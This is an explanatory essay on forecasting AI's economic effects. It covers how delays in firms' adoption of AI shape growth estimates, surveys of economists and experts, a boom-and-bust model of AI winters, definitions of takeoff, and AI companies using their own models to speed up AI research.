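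Growth models usually represent delay through the share of tasks for which firms adopt AI. In a simplified example with invented figures, AI can help with 20% of work, firms adopt it for a quarter of that work within ten years, and it cuts costs by 30% where they use it. The gain over the decade is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 1.5%. If firms adopted it for all of the suitable work, the gain would be 6%. The adoption share therefore affects the gain as much as the AI's capabilities do, and a forecaster who sets it at a quarter assumes a delay without saying when it ends.

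Such differences help explain why models of AI's economic effects give such different results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these models. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending partly on their assumptions about adoption. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise output by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

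Scenarios with a sharp break from trend tend to give the break a fixed date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases one on former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that economic growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. In it, the world economy grows at its historical rate of 2.07% until the end of 2026 and then departs from that trend. A fixed date is easy to test, but if it passes without a break, the scenario offers no guidance on what to believe next, whereas a forecast that gives the probability of a break in each year still does.

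Karger and colleagues also ran their own forecasting panel between October 2025 and February 2026. It included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The researchers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios were about what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and moderate or rapid progress together a 61% chance. Yet the median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual projections.

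In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. Some gave delay as a reason, pointing to the decades between the spread of electricity, cars and computers and the resulting gains in productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Twenty years would be enough for many lags to end, so these economists probably also doubt that very capable AI would transform growth once firms had adopted it.

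The panel's forecast of capabilities is a mixture, with a probability for each scenario, but respondents did not separately state the adoption delay they assumed. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and less about how soon it would arrive. We can't tell from their questions how much of the disagreement about economic effects is about delay. Asking when typical firms would reach a given depth of use under each scenario would have separated disagreement about delay from the rest.

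### A model that predicts booms and busts

Takeoff need not last. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, built a model in which related technologies enlarge each other's markets and investors chase demand. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as happened in the 1980s. For technology $i$, demand $y_i$ and the capacity of the market $u_i$ follow

$$\dot{y}_i = r y_i\left(1-\frac{y_i}{u_i}\right)-\alpha x_i y_i, \qquad \dot{u}_i=\sigma\max\left(0,\ \sum_{k} y_k-y_i\right)$$

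The first bracket is the logistic curve. Supply, $x_i$, uses up demand at a rate set by $\alpha$, which also sets how strongly sales attract new investment. The second equation raises the ceiling at a speed set by $\sigma$ whenever neighbouring technologies, $k$, are far enough ahead. Progress elsewhere can therefore restart growth in a technology that has levelled off, which is one way for a lag to end.

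With $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.001, demand overshoots and then settles. With $\sigma$ five times higher, demand goes through irregular booms and busts that tend to get larger, until it falls to zero. Roman and Bertolotti call this regime chaotic because two runs that start almost identically drift apart. But they estimate that the gap between runs grows slowly, at only about a tenth of the rate at which demand can grow.

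The model's parameters are meant to illustrate the behaviour and are not fitted to AI. The paper's main comparison is with trading in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and is based on the two charts looking alike. Time in the model isn't tied to calendar years, so the model can't give a yearly chance of anything. The paper presents an AI winter as a risk under certain conditions. The model is still a reason for forecasters to add a scenario in which takeoff happens and then reverses, as it did for 3D television. If half of takeoffs collapsed, the 12% chance of takeoff in the worked example would mean only a 6% chance of a takeoff that lasts.

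### Slow use and fast capabilities

AI researchers also use "takeoff" to mean a rapid rise in what AI can do, which could come long before ordinary firms use AI deeply. Sarma and colleagues contrast two definitions in a review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even in this slow takeoff, a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

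AI capability can grow quickly while use at work stays flat. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the limit was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. Over the second of those years, the average time that American users spent on generative AI at work did not change. Anyone who judged AI progress by that average would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped.

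Slow adoption could still hold capabilities back eventually, because AI companies need revenue to pay for computing power. But the few heavy users who already provide most of the revenue in Ramp's data, along with willing investors, can fund years of progress while other firms hardly change.

### Research that AI companies automate themselves

AI companies can also use AI to improve AI, with no outside customer involved. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its own systems before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. At OpenAI, agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026 they were running for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked, according to Long Yue's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of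 AI a day. Agents did little of the high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on.

How much this speeds up research is less certain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests reasons why counts of code exaggerate the gain. AI may write longer code for the same job, or code of so little value that nobody would have written it before.

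Faster researchers also don't speed up research in proportion, because experiments need computing power as well as people. The guess in METR's note is that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. If that relationship holds for smaller productivity gains, and if the two groups are measuring the same thing, Redwood Research's figure implies that progress is about 1.3 times as fast. This useful but modest speedup would deliver a year's improvement in a little over nine months.

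Even a modest speed-up would change an adoption forecast, because better models might remove some of the obstacles that limit use. Suppose the yearly chance that a hidden lag ends rises from 15% in the first year to 25% in the second and 35% in the third. The chance of takeoff within three years is then 18% instead of 12%, although every survey in the first year would look the same. A much more capable model could also be stolen or misused in the meantime.

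Forecasters therefore need measurements from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how many researchers a company employs, how those researchers spend their time, and how the company splits its research budget between people and computing. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events would prompt a new forecast, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. A company could reach either point in a year when the Census figure barely changed.
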